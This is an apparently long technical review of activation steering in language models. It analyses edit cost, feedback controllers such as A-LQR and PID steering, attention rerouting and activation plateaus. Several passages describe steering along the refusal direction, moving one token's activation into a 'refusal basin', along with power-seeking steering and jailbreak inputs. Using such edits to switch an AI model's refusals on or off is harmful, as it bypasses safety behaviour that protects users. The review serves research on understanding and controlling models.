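*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) proves that adding a vector from the Jacobian's null space to a steering vector leaves the logits unchanged to first order. But each prompt has its own Jacobian, so a vector that has no first-order effect on any prompt must lie in all of their null spaces. Suppose three prompts depend on the readouts (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). No direction is free for all three prompts, even though each prompt alone leaves two dimensions free. In Wang and colleagues' larger models, a single prediction depended mainly on three to six directions. If every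 prediction depended on four new directions, 1,024 predictions would together depend on all 4,096 dimensions.

Real predictions presumably share many directions. Skifstad and colleagues compared Jacobians from unrelated prompts in Gemma 2 2B, using a score on which 1 means perfect alignment. The scores reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but were lower in the middle layers, where even prompts about the same concept scored only about 0.5. The score compares the main output directions of each layer's strongest responses, whereas redundancy depends on which input directions barely affect later computation. The high scores therefore do not establish that those input directions are the same for every prompt.

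Zhang's multiple-choice experiments show that a fixed edit can transfer poorly. On new humanities questions, edits at the original sites recovered 99% of the requested change when Zhang refitted their strengths and used directions from the new questions. When Zhang kept the strengths and directions fixed too, the edits recovered 2%. The task probably exaggerates the difference, because the letter of the correct answer changes between questions and a fixed edit cannot favour the right letter every time.

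Redundancy may also change with depth. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) studies an alternative to the transformer and finds that the share of subspaces that stay inactive on a large dataset falls in later layers. An inactive subspace is only a candidate for redundancy, because it may be dormant. A direction that the unembedding ignores is also only a candidate, as Stolfo and colleagues showed with entropy neurons. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) supports this with a different method. Removing the information along one of these directions changed the entropy of the output, and the change shrank when the normalisation factor was held fixed.

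In motor control theory, the redundant directions can already change with time and state, because the cost-to-go depends on both. The objection therefore rules out only a permanent list of redundant directions. A fixed steering vector can safely use only directions that are redundant in every context where it is applied. An edit computed for each token can use more directions, but it requires computing or approximating the Jacobian for each token.

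### What an edit costs

A stronger motor command has an obvious drawback because it makes muscles use more energy. Adding a long vector to an activation, however, takes exactly as much arithmetic as adding a short one, so an edit's length can matter only if it correlates with some kind of damage.

Steering does seem to harm performance. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) finds that in all the models it tests, overall performance worsens in a U shape as the coefficient moves away from zero in either direction. We would expect this if training left the model near a minimum of its loss. First-order changes would then roughly cancel across texts, and an edit αv would add about ½α²vᵀHv to the loss, where H is now the curvature of the loss. But the steepness of the U depends on v, and along a redundant direction the curve would be flat. The U shape is therefore evidence that moving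 in particular directions harms performance, not that the length of the edit does.

The damage may come from pushing activations outside the range that later layers normally receive. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes in its model that capability declines as the edit moves activations away from this range. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong et al., 2025) uses the range to set the strength of each edit. The method collects activations from prompts on which the model already shows the target behaviour and keeps the principal components that hold 40% of the variance. It then measures an activation's distance from the average of these examples, scaling each direction by its natural spread. The range extends to the distance that contains 95% of the examples, and the method uses the largest coefficient that keeps the steered activation within it.

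For example, suppose the examples centre on (4, 0) and the range extends 2 units in every direction. An activation at (0, 0), steered along (1, 0), enters the range at a coefficient of 2 and leaves it at 6, so the method uses 6. An activation at (0, 3), steered the same way, never enters the range, so the method uses 4, which brings it as close as possible.

This is nearly the opposite of a minimal-norm edit, which stops as soon as it reaches its target. Vogels and colleagues compare their method with MERA, which makes a minimal-norm edit whenever the readout is below a set target, and with adding a vector at a fixed coefficient of 1. The table shows their results for text generated by Gemma 2 2B. The coefficients are averages over layers and tokens, and the last column gives the net share of unwanted responses that steering corrected.

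| Behaviour | Method | Average coefficient | Perplexity | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | In-distribution | 0.21 | 6.06 | 33% |
| Hallucination | MERA | 0.27 | 6.11 | 27% |
| Hallucination | Fixed | 0.08 | 5.48 | 27% |
| Short-sighted reward choices | In-distribution | 0.33 | 3.98 | 22% |
| Short-sighted reward choices | MERA | 0.28 | 3.92 | 17% |
| Short-sighted reward choices | Fixed | 0.08 | 4.29 | 2% |
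| Refusal | In-distribution | 0.12 | 7.85 | 92% |
| Refusal | MERA | 0.28 | 18.10 | 1% |
| Refusal | Fixed | 0.08 | 6.86 | 93% |

On refusal, MERA's average coefficient was more than twice that of in-distribution steering, and its text became incoherent. Vogels and colleagues attribute this to the larger coefficients. But on short-sighted reward choices, in-distribution steering had the largest coefficient, and its perplexity was about the same as MERA's and slightly lower than the fixed edit's. All three methods use the same vector for a given behaviour, so their coefficients are comparable. The length of the edit alone therefore does not explain the results.

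The evidence for the natural range is not strong either. MERA's target value was calibrated on spam messages, so MERA may have failed on refusal because the target was bad rather than because minimal-norm edits are flawed. The fixed coefficient did as well as in-distribution steering on refusal, with lower perplexity. Because the three methods differ only in how far they push along the same vector, the experiment cannot show whether a different direction would have caused less damage at the same length.

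There is still a good reason to penalise length, which is ignorance. Suppose an unknown protected readout p has length one and is equally likely to point in any of d dimensions. The expected squared disturbance from an edit δ is then

E[(p · δ)²] = |δ|²/d

Euclidean length is therefore the right measure of risk for readouts we know nothing about. In the cost above, the μ term covers identified readouts, and the λ term is an allowance for the rest. The allowance is crude because real readouts are not spread evenly over all directions, as Aparin and Gaintseva's rotations suggest. But this version of the fourth premise does not require length to be harmful in itself.

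### Two meanings of "irrelevant"

In motor control, a direction is irrelevant if deviations along it don't change the value of the objective function, so disturbing it is harmless. In steering, people may also call a direction irrelevant because it is unrelated to the target behaviour, often meaning that an edit should not change it.

Suppose a model has three dimensions, one for sycophancy, one for arithmetic, and one that affects nothing. If the cost covers only sycophancy, the arithmetic dimension counts as irrelevant, and the two meanings lead to opposite instructions because the controller is free to disturb arithmetic but the experimenter wants it left alone. If the cost also covers arithmetic, only the third dimension is irrelevant. It can be disturbed or left alone without harm, so the conflict disappears.

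This problem is hard to see in laboratory reaching tasks because the cost function covers nearly everything the participants are trying to do. In Diedrichsen's one-cursor task, the unpushed hand could help with the correction because it had no other task. If it had been holding a full glass, the same correction might have spilled the water, and a cost function that covered only the cursor would not have included the spill.

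The helping hand moved although nothing had pushed it, which also shows that minimal intervention does not mean minimal movement. Similarly, an edit may move an activation sideways to cancel a side effect, as the edit (2, −1.5) did in the two-readout example. The principle excludes only effort that doesn't reduce the cost.

### Four predictions

Prediction A is that side effects depend on the overlap between the propagated edit and the protected readouts, rather than on the edit's length. For a protected readout direction p at a later layer, this overlap is p · (Jδ). If two edits have the same length, the one with more overlap should do more damage, while lengthening an edit without changing its overlap should add little. The prediction fails if length predicts the damage as well as overlap does.

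Prediction B is that edits in redundant directions do little even when they are fairly large. Venkatesh and Kurapath provide some support. They steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 3B Instruct toward five traits, such as formality and truthfulness, then added random vectors of length one at right angles to the steering vector. On average, the trait scores changed by 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, below 0.2, the usual threshold for a negligible effect. In another test, with 50 random directions per trait, the average change was between 0.24 and 0.29 for sentiment in both models and for politeness in Llama.

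These tests scored only the trait being steered, so they give little evidence about protected capabilities. The random directions were also not known to be redundant, and a vector of length one may be small compared with the activation. In one comparison, two sentiment vectors with a cosine of −0.54 had nearly the same effect, possibly because neither had much effect. Later layers may also correct small disturbances in any direction, so a proper test of prediction B needs edits large enough to overcome that correction.

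Prediction C is that, when two edits change the target readout equally, a longer edit that spares the protected readouts should do less harm than the minimal-norm edit. Wang and colleagues' results for verb forms suggest this, although they measured only the next token. The prediction is most plausible when the target and protected readouts overlap moderately. When they nearly coincide, sparing the protected readouts takes a much longer edit, and the damage from pushing activations outside their natural range could exceed the benefit.

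Prediction D is that correcting only the target error does less harm than pulling the whole activation toward a reference state, such as the average activation of examples that show the behaviour. For example, if the activation is (3, 4), the reference is (5, 0), and the first coordinate is the target readout, correcting only the target gives (5, 4). Moving all the way to the reference gives (5, 0). This changes the target by the same amount but erases the second coordinate, which may encode the subject of the user's question.

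This is the steering version of Todorov and Jordan's proof that tracking a trajectory cannot improve performance on the task. The proof assumes that the controller minimises the true cost function. In steering, the written cost function is incomplete, and a reference state taken from natural text might protect abilities that nobody thought to include. Prediction D could therefore fail even if prediction A holds exactly and side effects follow overlap.

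## Steering with feedback across layers

Skifstad and colleagues' steering method, Activation-LQR (A-LQR), derives its edits from an explicit cost function. It adapts the linear quadratic regulator, a standard engineering method that finds the best feedback law when the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic. A-LQR is closer to Todorov and Jordan's controller than a fixed steering vector is, because it penalises effort and accounts for how later layers will change an edit. But its cost function has no term for protected capabilities.

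### From a setpoint to an edit

At each layer k, A-LQR needs a target value, or setpoint, for the readout. Let μ_k be the length of the difference of means at that layer, and v_k the same vector scaled to length one. The setpoint is

β*_k = λμ_k

where the user chooses the strength λ. The factor μ_k adapts the setpoint to layers where activations are longer. The setpoint is relative to zero, though, and not to either group of examples. If the readout averages 5 in the desired examples and 3 in the others, μ_k is 2, and λ = 1 gives a setpoint of 2, below both averages. The right λ therefore has to come from trial and error.

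To predict the effect of an edit, Skifstad and colleagues linearise each layer around the average activation of the desired examples. A small deviation δz_k from this reference then develops as

δz_{k+1} ≈ A_kδz_k + u_k

where A_k is the layer's Jacobian and u_k is the edit, added to the layer's output. The cost over all layers up to the last one, T, is

δz_TᵀQ_Tδz_T + Σ(δz_kᵀQ_kδz_k + u_kᵀR_ku_k)

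The matrices Q set the price of deviations, and R sets the price of edits. The regulator works backward from the last layer. At every layer the cost-to-go has the form δz_kᵀS_kδz_k, starting from S_T = Q_T, with

S_k = Q_k + A_kᵀ[S_{k+1} − S_{k+1}(S_{k+1} + R_k)⁻¹S_{k+1}]A_k

In words, a deviation costs its immediate price plus the price of whatever remains after the layer has transformed it and the best edit has reduced it. The best edit is −K_kδz_k, where

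K_k = (S_{k+1} + R_k)⁻¹S_{k+1}A_k

A standard regulator would use the whole difference between the activation and the reference as δz_k. A-LQR uses only the error in the target readout. By the minimal-norm theorem, the nearest activation with the right readout lies (β*_k − v_k · z_k)v_k away, which gives the control law

u_k = (β*_k − v_k · z_k)K_kv_k

Skifstad and colleagues compute the Jacobians and the gains K_k once, before the model generates any text. The product K_kv_k is therefore a fixed vector, and A-LQR adds this vector at each layer, scaled by a coefficient that depends on the current readout. The coefficient shrinks if earlier edits have already brought the readout close to the setpoint. As with a minimal-norm edit, it turns negative when the readout is above the setpoint, even if more of the behaviour would be desirable.

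### Why A-LQR ignores sideways deviations

A deviation at right angles to v never changes A-LQR's response. For example, if v = (1, 0) and the setpoint is 5, the activations (3, 4) and (3, −10) both have an error of 2, so they receive the same edit.

A-LQR ignores sideways deviations only because its error signal leaves them out. This resembles minimal intervention, but the controller's own cost-to-go has no redundant directions. The appendix on tuning gives the final weight Q_T as a scalar times the identity matrix and varies Q as if it were a scalar too, and with such weights a deviation in any direction adds to the cost.

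The weights do affect where the edit points. At the last step, with Q_T = qI and R = rI, the control law becomes

u = [q / (q + r)](β* − v · z)Av

The edit points along Av, the direction in which the layer's output moves when its input moves along v. To first order, it has the same effect as adding a multiple of v before the layer. If the cost function covered only the target readout, the edit would instead point along the readout direction after the layer. The table compares the two edits for an error of 2, with q = r = 1, Av = (1, 0.5) and v = (1, 0) on both sides of the layer.

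| Deviations that the cost covers | Edit | Target readout rises by | Length of edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All directions | (1, 0.5) | 1 | 1.12 |
| Target readout only | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

With the broader cost function, the edit moves the second component by 0.5, as a trajectory tracker would, even though this doesn't help the target. The movement may be useful if later layers work best when the two components rise together, and harmful if a protected capability depends on the second one. The cost function contains no information about which condition holds.

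Skifstad and colleagues chose the weights through sweeps on toxicity reduction, measuring the rate of toxic outputs and the variety of words in the text. Higher values of Q reduced toxicity at every λ but soon made the text incoherent. They then reused the same weights for truthfulness and for eliciting arbitrary concepts. The only general safeguard is the effort term, which penalizes larger edits.

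### How far a linear model can be trusted

Fixed gains make sense only if a layer responds similarly to different prompts. The Jacobian comparisons described earlier support this assumption better for early and late layers than for middle ones. Skifstad and colleagues also prove that the activations drift from the reference by at most what remains of the initial deviation plus the linearisation errors of all the layers so far. Each layer's error grows with the square of the deviation at that layer.

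The constants in this bound are estimates from sample runs of Gemma 2 2B, and the measured drift stayed below the bound at every layer in ten runs. Unusual inputs, such as Japanese prompts or jailbreak attempts, made the bound looser, but tracking remained stable.

However, the proof and this test concern a regulator that responds to the full deviation from the reference. A-LQR responds only to the part along v, so its feedback does not shrink the rest, and the bound does not directly apply to A-LQR. The results are still good evidence that a linear model is accurate enough for planning edits.

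### Toxicity, truthfulness and general knowledge

Skifstad and colleagues measured toxicity by having each model continue 1,000 prompts five times and counting the toxic continuations with a classifier. They checked general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects that was not used in tuning. On Qwen2.5 14B, A-LQR cut toxic outputs from 3.26% to 0.12%, while the MMLU score fell from 79.40 to 78.52, a change within the measurement error. On Qwen2.5 32B, toxic outputs fell from 3.72% to 0.22% with no loss on MMLU.

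Improving truthfulness involved a larger trade-off. The test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and the score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. The table includes ODESteer, a competing method that doesn't predict how edits spread through later layers.

| Model | Method | TruthfulQA score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | Unsteered | 53.17 | 78.80 |
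| Qwen2.5 14B | ODESteer | 71.56 | 78.08 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | A-LQR | 76.28 | 71.66 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Unsteered | 55.29 | 82.83 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | A-LQR | 84.70 | 75.40 |
| Llama 3 8B | Unsteered | 46.22 | 64.71 |
| Llama 3 8B | ODESteer | 62.36 | 59.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | A-LQR | 63.63 | 65.00 |

A-LQR lowered the two Qwen models' MMLU scores by more than seven points. On the 14B model, ODESteer achieved most of the same gain in truthfulness with hardly any loss on MMLU, so the gain does not fully explain A-LQR's drop. On Llama 3 8B, the two methods were nearly equal on truthfulness, but ODESteer was the one that lowered the MMLU score.

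The effort term had the same weight in both tasks, so it cannot explain why truthfulness steering hurt MMLU and toxicity steering did not. A plausible explanation is that the truthfulness directions, which come from questions paired with true and false answers, overlap with directions the model uses to pick answers on MMLU. The toxicity directions come from prompts with high and low toxicity ratings, which have less to do with academic knowledge. But Skifstad and colleagues report neither the overlap nor the size of the edits, and the truthfulness edits may simply have been larger. In addition, only the toxicity results had to keep perplexity within an acceptable margin of the unsteered model's.

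A penalty on length is the same for every direction, so whatever caused the loss, the penalty could have prevented it only by weakening the steering as a whole.

Robotics has a standard way to add a second goal when an arm has spare joints. The pseudoinverse of the arm's Jacobian gives the smallest joint velocities that move the hand as required. *Activation Flow* cites a 1977 extension by Liégeois that adds joint movement in the Jacobian's kernel. This movement serves the second goal, such as keeping joints away from their limits, without changing the hand's velocity.

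A-LQR could do something similar with a different state. Let x_k be the difference between the steered and unsteered activations at layer k. It starts at zero and develops as x_{k+1} ≈ A_kx_k + u_k. The cost at each layer could then be

(v · x_k − c_k)² + μ Σ (pᵢ · x_k)² + r|u_k|²

where c_k is the desired change in the target readout, the pᵢ are protected readout directions, and μ is now the weight on protecting them. The same backward recursion solves this problem, with one extra term for c_k. A direction would be redundant if no later layer carried it into v or any pᵢ. Skifstad and colleagues did not test a cost of this kind.

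### Accumulated and changing error

An older and simpler kind of feedback needs no model of the layers. In PID Steering, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, compute the edit from three terms, which are proportional to the error, its running total and its latest change:

u_k = K_p e_k + K_i Σ e_j + K_d(e_k − e_{k−1})

Nguyen and colleagues show that common steering methods correspond to the first term alone and leave a lasting error if the layers keep pushing the other way. If each layer adds 1 to the error and the edit removes half of it, the error settles at 2, where the push and the correction balance. The second term, a running total of the error, keeps growing until the error is gone, but it can overshoot, which the third term dampens. The researchers observed this pattern in a randomly initialised network with 150 layers and in Qwen2.5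 3B Instruct.

Unlike the optimal controller in the two-effector example, PID Steering does not weigh a remaining error against the effort of removing it. Its error is the entire difference between two average activations, so it corrects accidental differences between the example sets along with the target. Those averages come from datasets collected beforehand, so the edit does not depend on the current activation. Skifstad and colleagues therefore call it effectively open-loop, meaning it works without live feedback.

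For a fairer comparison, they built S-PID, a PID controller that uses the live readout error. The table pairs settings of the two methods that reduced Llama 3 8B's toxicity by similar amounts on a set of highly toxic prompts. The last column is the share of word pairs in the output that are distinct, which falls when text becomes repetitive.

| Method | λ | Toxic outputs | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
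| Unsteered | – | 39.7% | 0.69 |
| S-PID | 0.5 | 15.0% | 0.72 |
| A-LQR | 1 | 13.2% | 0.61 |
| S-PID | 1 | 2.7% | 0.54 |
| A-LQR | 2 | 3.7% | 0.58 |
| S-PID | 1.5 | 0.7% | 0.27 |
| A-LQR | 2.5 | 1.3% | 0.55 |

With mild steering, S-PID kept the text more varied than A-LQR did. A-LQR was clearly better only when toxicity had to fall almost to zero. Skifstad and colleagues suggest that planning across layers is worthwhile for extreme targets, since a simple controller can reach moderate ones without harming the text. Variety is a narrow measure of quality, though, and this comparison did not include MMLU.

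### What one forward pass leaves out

A-LQR plans edits for one token's path through the layers, but tokens also affect each other through attention. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector from each activation. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. The model caches the keys and values and reuses them when it processes later tokens.

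An edit can therefore affect later tokens as well as the one it was meant for. A-LQR edits every token the model generates, and each edit leaves altered keys and values in the cache. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) warns that the effect of ordinary steering can grow as it spreads through layers and tokens. It proposes changing the cache only once, after the model has read the prompt.

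*VERS* (2026) steers reasoning models at paragraph breaks to reduce expressions of doubt. In a direct test, it ran each answer through the model twice with identical tokens, once with the edits and once without, and found that the edited states in the cache barely changed the probabilities of later tokens. But only about 1% of tokens came right after an edited break, so the result may not hold for a method that edits every token.

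Feedback can also run across tokens instead of layers. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) keeps the edit fixed and varies which tokens receive it. Its controller, CLABS, steers each token with a probability that rises with the current error and with a running average of recent errors. Suppose the base probability is 0.3, the current error has a weight of 0.1, the running average has a weight of 0.2, and each new error makes up a tenth of the average. A single token that falls one standard deviation short of the target raises the probability to 0.42, while a long run of such tokens raises it to 0.6.

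Eshraghi and colleagues report that, on two models and three targets, CLABS and a simpler version without the running average changed behaviour more than other methods that steered the same number of tokens, and preserved fluency best. Both versions limit intervention over time by leaving most tokens that already match the target unedited, but they don't protect the tokens they do edit.

### Steering that moves attention away from the facts

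An edit also affects attention at the edited token, because changing the token's query changes which earlier tokens it draws on. The Jacobian at that token captures this effect only for the current prompt, because the important facts in a new prompt have different keys.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied this effect by adding steering vectors to the queries alone. If r is the steering vector for a head and λ its strength, the score of a token with key k_a changes relative to one with key k_b by

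λ r · (k_a − k_b) / √d

where d is the number of dimensions in the head. Only such differences matter, as with logits. If two tokens have scores of 3 and 1, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. Lowering the first score and raising the second by 1 makes the weights equal.

In texts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens typically received 80% of a head's attention. Luo and colleagues call these the focus tokens and the rest the tail. Steering often moved attention from the focus tokens to the tail, a shift they call attention rerouting. In one example, a model steered toward power-seeking replied that the cost of a pizza delivery was not provided, even though the problem stated that it was $15.

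The method, SKOP, collects the key differences between focus and tail tokens on 4,000 ordinary texts and finds the directions in which these differences are largest. It then removes those directions from the steering vector in the 20% of heads where rerouting is most likely. This protects the priority of focus tokens over tail tokens but still lets the edit shift attention within each group. Protecting all relative scores would have been too strict, because removing directions that held just 20% of the variance in the keys already eliminated most of the steering effect.

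The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The first row averages four benchmarks for instruction following, science, commonsense and mathematics. The next three rows come from 100 grade-school mathematics problems under power-seeking steering. In the last row, the model has to find a fact in a 16,000-token text while the format of its answer is steered.

| Measure | Unsteered | Ordinary query steering | SKOP |
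|---|---|---|---|
| Average of four benchmarks | 59.6 | 26.6 | 55.5 |
| Mathematics accuracy | 75% | 53% | 70% |
| False claims of missing information | 0% | 11% | 1% |
| Power-seeking score (1 to 4) | 1.15 | 2.50 | 2.43 |
| Retrieval accuracy | 97.8% | 72.6% | 88.2% |

SKOP's vectors are slightly shorter than the originals, so the benefit could come from gentler steering. Luo and colleagues tested this while steering truthfulness by changing the edits only on the riskiest heads and keeping the original vector on all others. Utility is the average accuracy on commonsense and mathematics, which was 72.9 without steering.

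| Edit on the riskiest heads | TruthfulQA score | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Original vector | 65.6 | 29.3 |
| Original vector, shortened to SKOP's length | 64.5 | 36.4 |
| No edit | 58.2 | 56.6 |
| SKOP | 64.1 | 62.6 |

The shortened vector and SKOP's vector have the same length and almost the same effect on the target, but their utility differs by 26 points. This strongly supports prediction A, that side effects depend more on an edit's direction than on its length. SKOP also preserved more utility than leaving the riskiest heads unsteered. When Luo and colleagues steered only those heads, the part of the vector that SKOP keeps produced 88% of the gain in truthfulness and 21% of the loss in utility.

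The choice of sample still matters. A quarter of the 4,000 texts in the mixed sample were grade-school mathematics problems, which resemble one of the benchmarks. When Luo and colleagues used only reading-comprehension texts, the average on the four benchmarks fell from 55.5 to 42.7, though this was still well above ordinary steering.

SKOP corrects only edits to queries. An edit to the residual stream changes queries, keys, values and the input to the perceptrons, so no single term isolates the rerouting. In the same tests, adding a difference of means to the residual stream cut mathematics accuracy from 75.2% to 14.0%. Nobody has yet measured how much of that loss comes from attention.

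## Disturbances that the model corrects by itself

A-LQR computes its edits using a linear model of the layers, in which doubling an edit doubles its effect on later layers. But real layers often hardly respond to a small disturbance of a natural activation, then respond sharply once the disturbance passes a certain size. Researchers call the range below that size an activation plateau. A steering edit that stays on the plateau may do neither harm nor good.

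### Finding the edge of a plateau

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" instead of "very". They moved the last token's activation just after the first layer from its value in one prompt to its value in the other in small steps, and ran the rest of the model at each step. The output stayed close to the first prompt's, jumped partway through, and then stayed close to the second's. They call the ranges where the output barely changed stable regions. When the two prompts meant nearly the same thing, the output changed at an even rate. Models with random weights had no stable regions, and the boundaries between regions became sharper with more training and in larger models.

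Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) found in *Activation Plateaus* that each further layer of GPT-2 Large flattens the plateaus and sharpens the boundary between them. Freezing the outputs of the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) removed the plateaus completely, while freezing the attention outputs made little difference. The boundary lies where the MLPs' Jacobians are largest, so a Jacobian computed at the natural activation, in the middle of a plateau, may give little indication of where the plateau ends.

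Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured how far away the edge is in different directions. They rotate an activation a toward a direction d without changing its length:

a(θ) = cos θ · a + sin θ · |a| · d⊥

Here d⊥ is the part of d at right angles to a, scaled to length one. They rotate the last token's activation at layer 2, record how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moves, and take the median over 30 short prompts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest θ at which this movement passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the smaller of the two directions' largest movements. The angle therefore marks a point where the movement is already substantial.

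### Why no quadratic cost fits the edge

In theory, a network that computes with many overlapping features must suppress the interference between them while preserving the features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call this feature-specific error correction. If it exists, a push along one feature should move the activation off the plateau more easily than an equally large push spread over two features.

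To test this, they rotate activations toward mixtures of two directions. Let s₁ and s₂ be the sines of the plateau-breaking angles for the two directions alone. A mixture breaks the plateau at some angle θ, and x and y are the parts of sin θ along each direction. They then find the exponent p that best fits

(x/s₁)^p + (y/s₂)^p = 1

This curve is a superellipse, which is an ordinary ellipse when p is 2 and bulges outward toward a rectangle as p increases. If each direction alone breaks the plateau at 30 degrees, an equal mixture also breaks it at 30 degrees when p is 2. That angle rises to 31.5 degrees when p is 2.3 and 34.1 when p is 3, and it approaches 45 as p grows.

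The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B.

| Type of direction | Median exponent | Mean exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive (difference of means for one concept) | 2.30 | 2.42 |
| Sparse autoencoder (features from a network that splits activations into rarely active parts) | 2.19 | 2.28 |
| MELBO (directions optimised to change later activations most) | 2.16 | 2.21 |
| Average difference between unrelated prompts | 2.02 | 2.05 |
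| Random | 2.02 | 2.03 |
| Principal components | 1.97 | 2.03 |

Contrastive directions also had exponents above 2 in five other models, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually turned contrastive directions toward random ones, the exponent fell to 2.

If the exponent is above 2, no quadratic form δᵀMδ, including the pullback Fisher metric, can fully describe sensitivity. Suppose two perpendicular directions are equally sensitive. Under a quadratic form, their sum and difference, scaled to the same length, must on average be as sensitive as the original directions, so if one is less sensitive, the other must be more sensitive. With an exponent above 2, both are less sensitive. A quadratic form also has at most one independent sensitivity per dimension, so it cannot single out each feature in a model with more features than dimensions.

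The experiment tests only one of the two mixtures for each pair, so a tilted ellipse could look like a bulge in any single case. But because the sign of each direction is largely arbitrary, tilts should raise the exponent about as often as they lower it, leaving the median near 2, as in the control directions.

With an exponent of 2.3, the departure from a quadratic cost is small for two directions: an equal mixture must go only about 5% further than a single direction to reach the same cost. If the same formula held for an equal mixture of 100 directions, it would have to go 35% further. Compared with an edit that overlaps strongly with a single protected feature, one that overlaps slightly with many would then do less damage than a quadratic cost predicts.

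The true exponent may be higher, because contrastive directions only approximate a model's features. In a toy network with known features, the exponent was 3 to 3.4 for the exact feature directions and 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. However, preliminary attempts to find features by searching for high exponents failed, so a high exponent doesn't prove that a direction is a feature. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also note that plateaus might come from general robustness acquired in training rather than error correction.

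### How disturbances fade

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) added concept vectors to activations in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and compared the result with an undisturbed run. Over the later layers, the cosine similarity between the two runs' activations returned toward 1, and the component of their difference along the added vector shrank exponentially.

When Hahami and colleagues disturbed one of ten sentences in a prompt at an early layer, the model could identify which one up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Attention had passed information about the disturbance to later tokens before the disturbance faded at its original position. Measuring only the edited token could therefore miss a side effect.

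When a disturbance's component along its original direction shrinks, that is also weak evidence that the whole disturbance is shrinking, because a layer can rotate the disturbance. If (1, 0) becomes (0, 1), the original component disappears but the length stays the same. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that steering at different layers worked about equally well, but the shift from an early vector soon became nearly orthogonal to the vectors that steer at later layers.

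Part of the fading may come from layers partly cancelling what the previous layer added. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer's contribution to the residual stream tends to oppose the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly.

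Layers oppose only some disturbances in this way. If a layer's contribution responds to a disturbance with eigenvalue λ, the layer multiplies the disturbance by 1 + λ. Among the directions that carried most of the previous layer's contribution, the eigenvalues clustered near −1, which cancels a disturbance, and near 0.5, which enlarges it by half. In a two-dimensional example with eigenvalues of −1 and 0.5, a disturbance of (2, 2) would become (0, 3).

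Patrawala and colleagues suggest that steering may need to exceed the layers' capacity for correction, which begins to weaken once a contribution is more than twice its natural size. But their mechanism cannot fully explain plateaus, because they did not find it in GPT-2, which has clear plateaus.

*Subliminal Clocks* (2026) shows a similar dependence on disturbance size in diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over many steps. Later layers corrected most of a disturbance introduced at layer 6, but extreme disturbances persisted into the deeper layers.

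Effective steering vectors can be far larger than natural differences between activations. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) chose two tasks on which steering worked well, putting verbs into the past tense and translating English into Spanish. They compared prompts with correct examples to prompts with the answers shuffled. The effective vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the median difference between activations on the two kinds of prompt, and edits of natural size did little. Even replacing the last token's activation at one layer with the one from the correct prompt had less than 2% of the effect of replacing it at all remaining layers. This fits the idea that later layers absorb small edits, but a simpler explanation is that the shuffled examples were still in the prompt and could influence later layers again through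 attention.

A model can also oppose a disturbance without successfully correcting it. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied disturbances caused by rewording multiple-choice questions. Some rewordings of a question made Qwen3 32B answer wrongly, while others did not. In the late layers, the model opposed the harmful rewordings less than the harmless ones, and the harmful ones produced more sideways change. Interventions could also alter the model's behaviour by changing the direction of the sideways change while keeping its amount fixed.

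### Basins and the barriers between them

Finlayson and colleagues examine larger movements. They rotate an activation through a full circle, pass every point on the circle through a few layers, and measure how fast the output moves as the angle changes. In regions they call basins, the output moves slowly and nearby activations end up closer together. Regions where the output moves quickly form barriers between basins.

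Two natural activations usually lie in separate basins with a barrier between them, while artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as natural ones generally share a single basin. Methods such as COAST, which describe natural activations only by their spread, therefore do not capture this structure.

Steering can push an activation over the barrier between two basins. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals and from compliant answers lie in different basins along the refusal direction. Finlayson and colleagues asked the model why the sky is blue and moved only the activation at the first token of its answer into the refusal basin. The model refused, and the activations at later tokens fell into that basin without further edits.

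In another test, they steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese, setting the strength for each token so that the activation landed at the lowest point of the neighbouring basin. The table shows the most likely next token at 10,000 positions in web text. The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, belong to no particular language.

| Steering strength | Chinese | Not Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 58.6% | 18.7% |
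| Fixed, tuned | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Set by the basin | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best possible for each token | 82.4% | 3.9% |

The gain over a well-tuned fixed strength is only about three percentage points. The test measured which script the model used, not how good the text was, so it provides no evidence about side effects. It does suggest that a minimal-norm edit, which stops as soon as a readout reaches its target, could leave the activation on a barrier, where later layers are most sensitive.

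### Models that restart mid-answer

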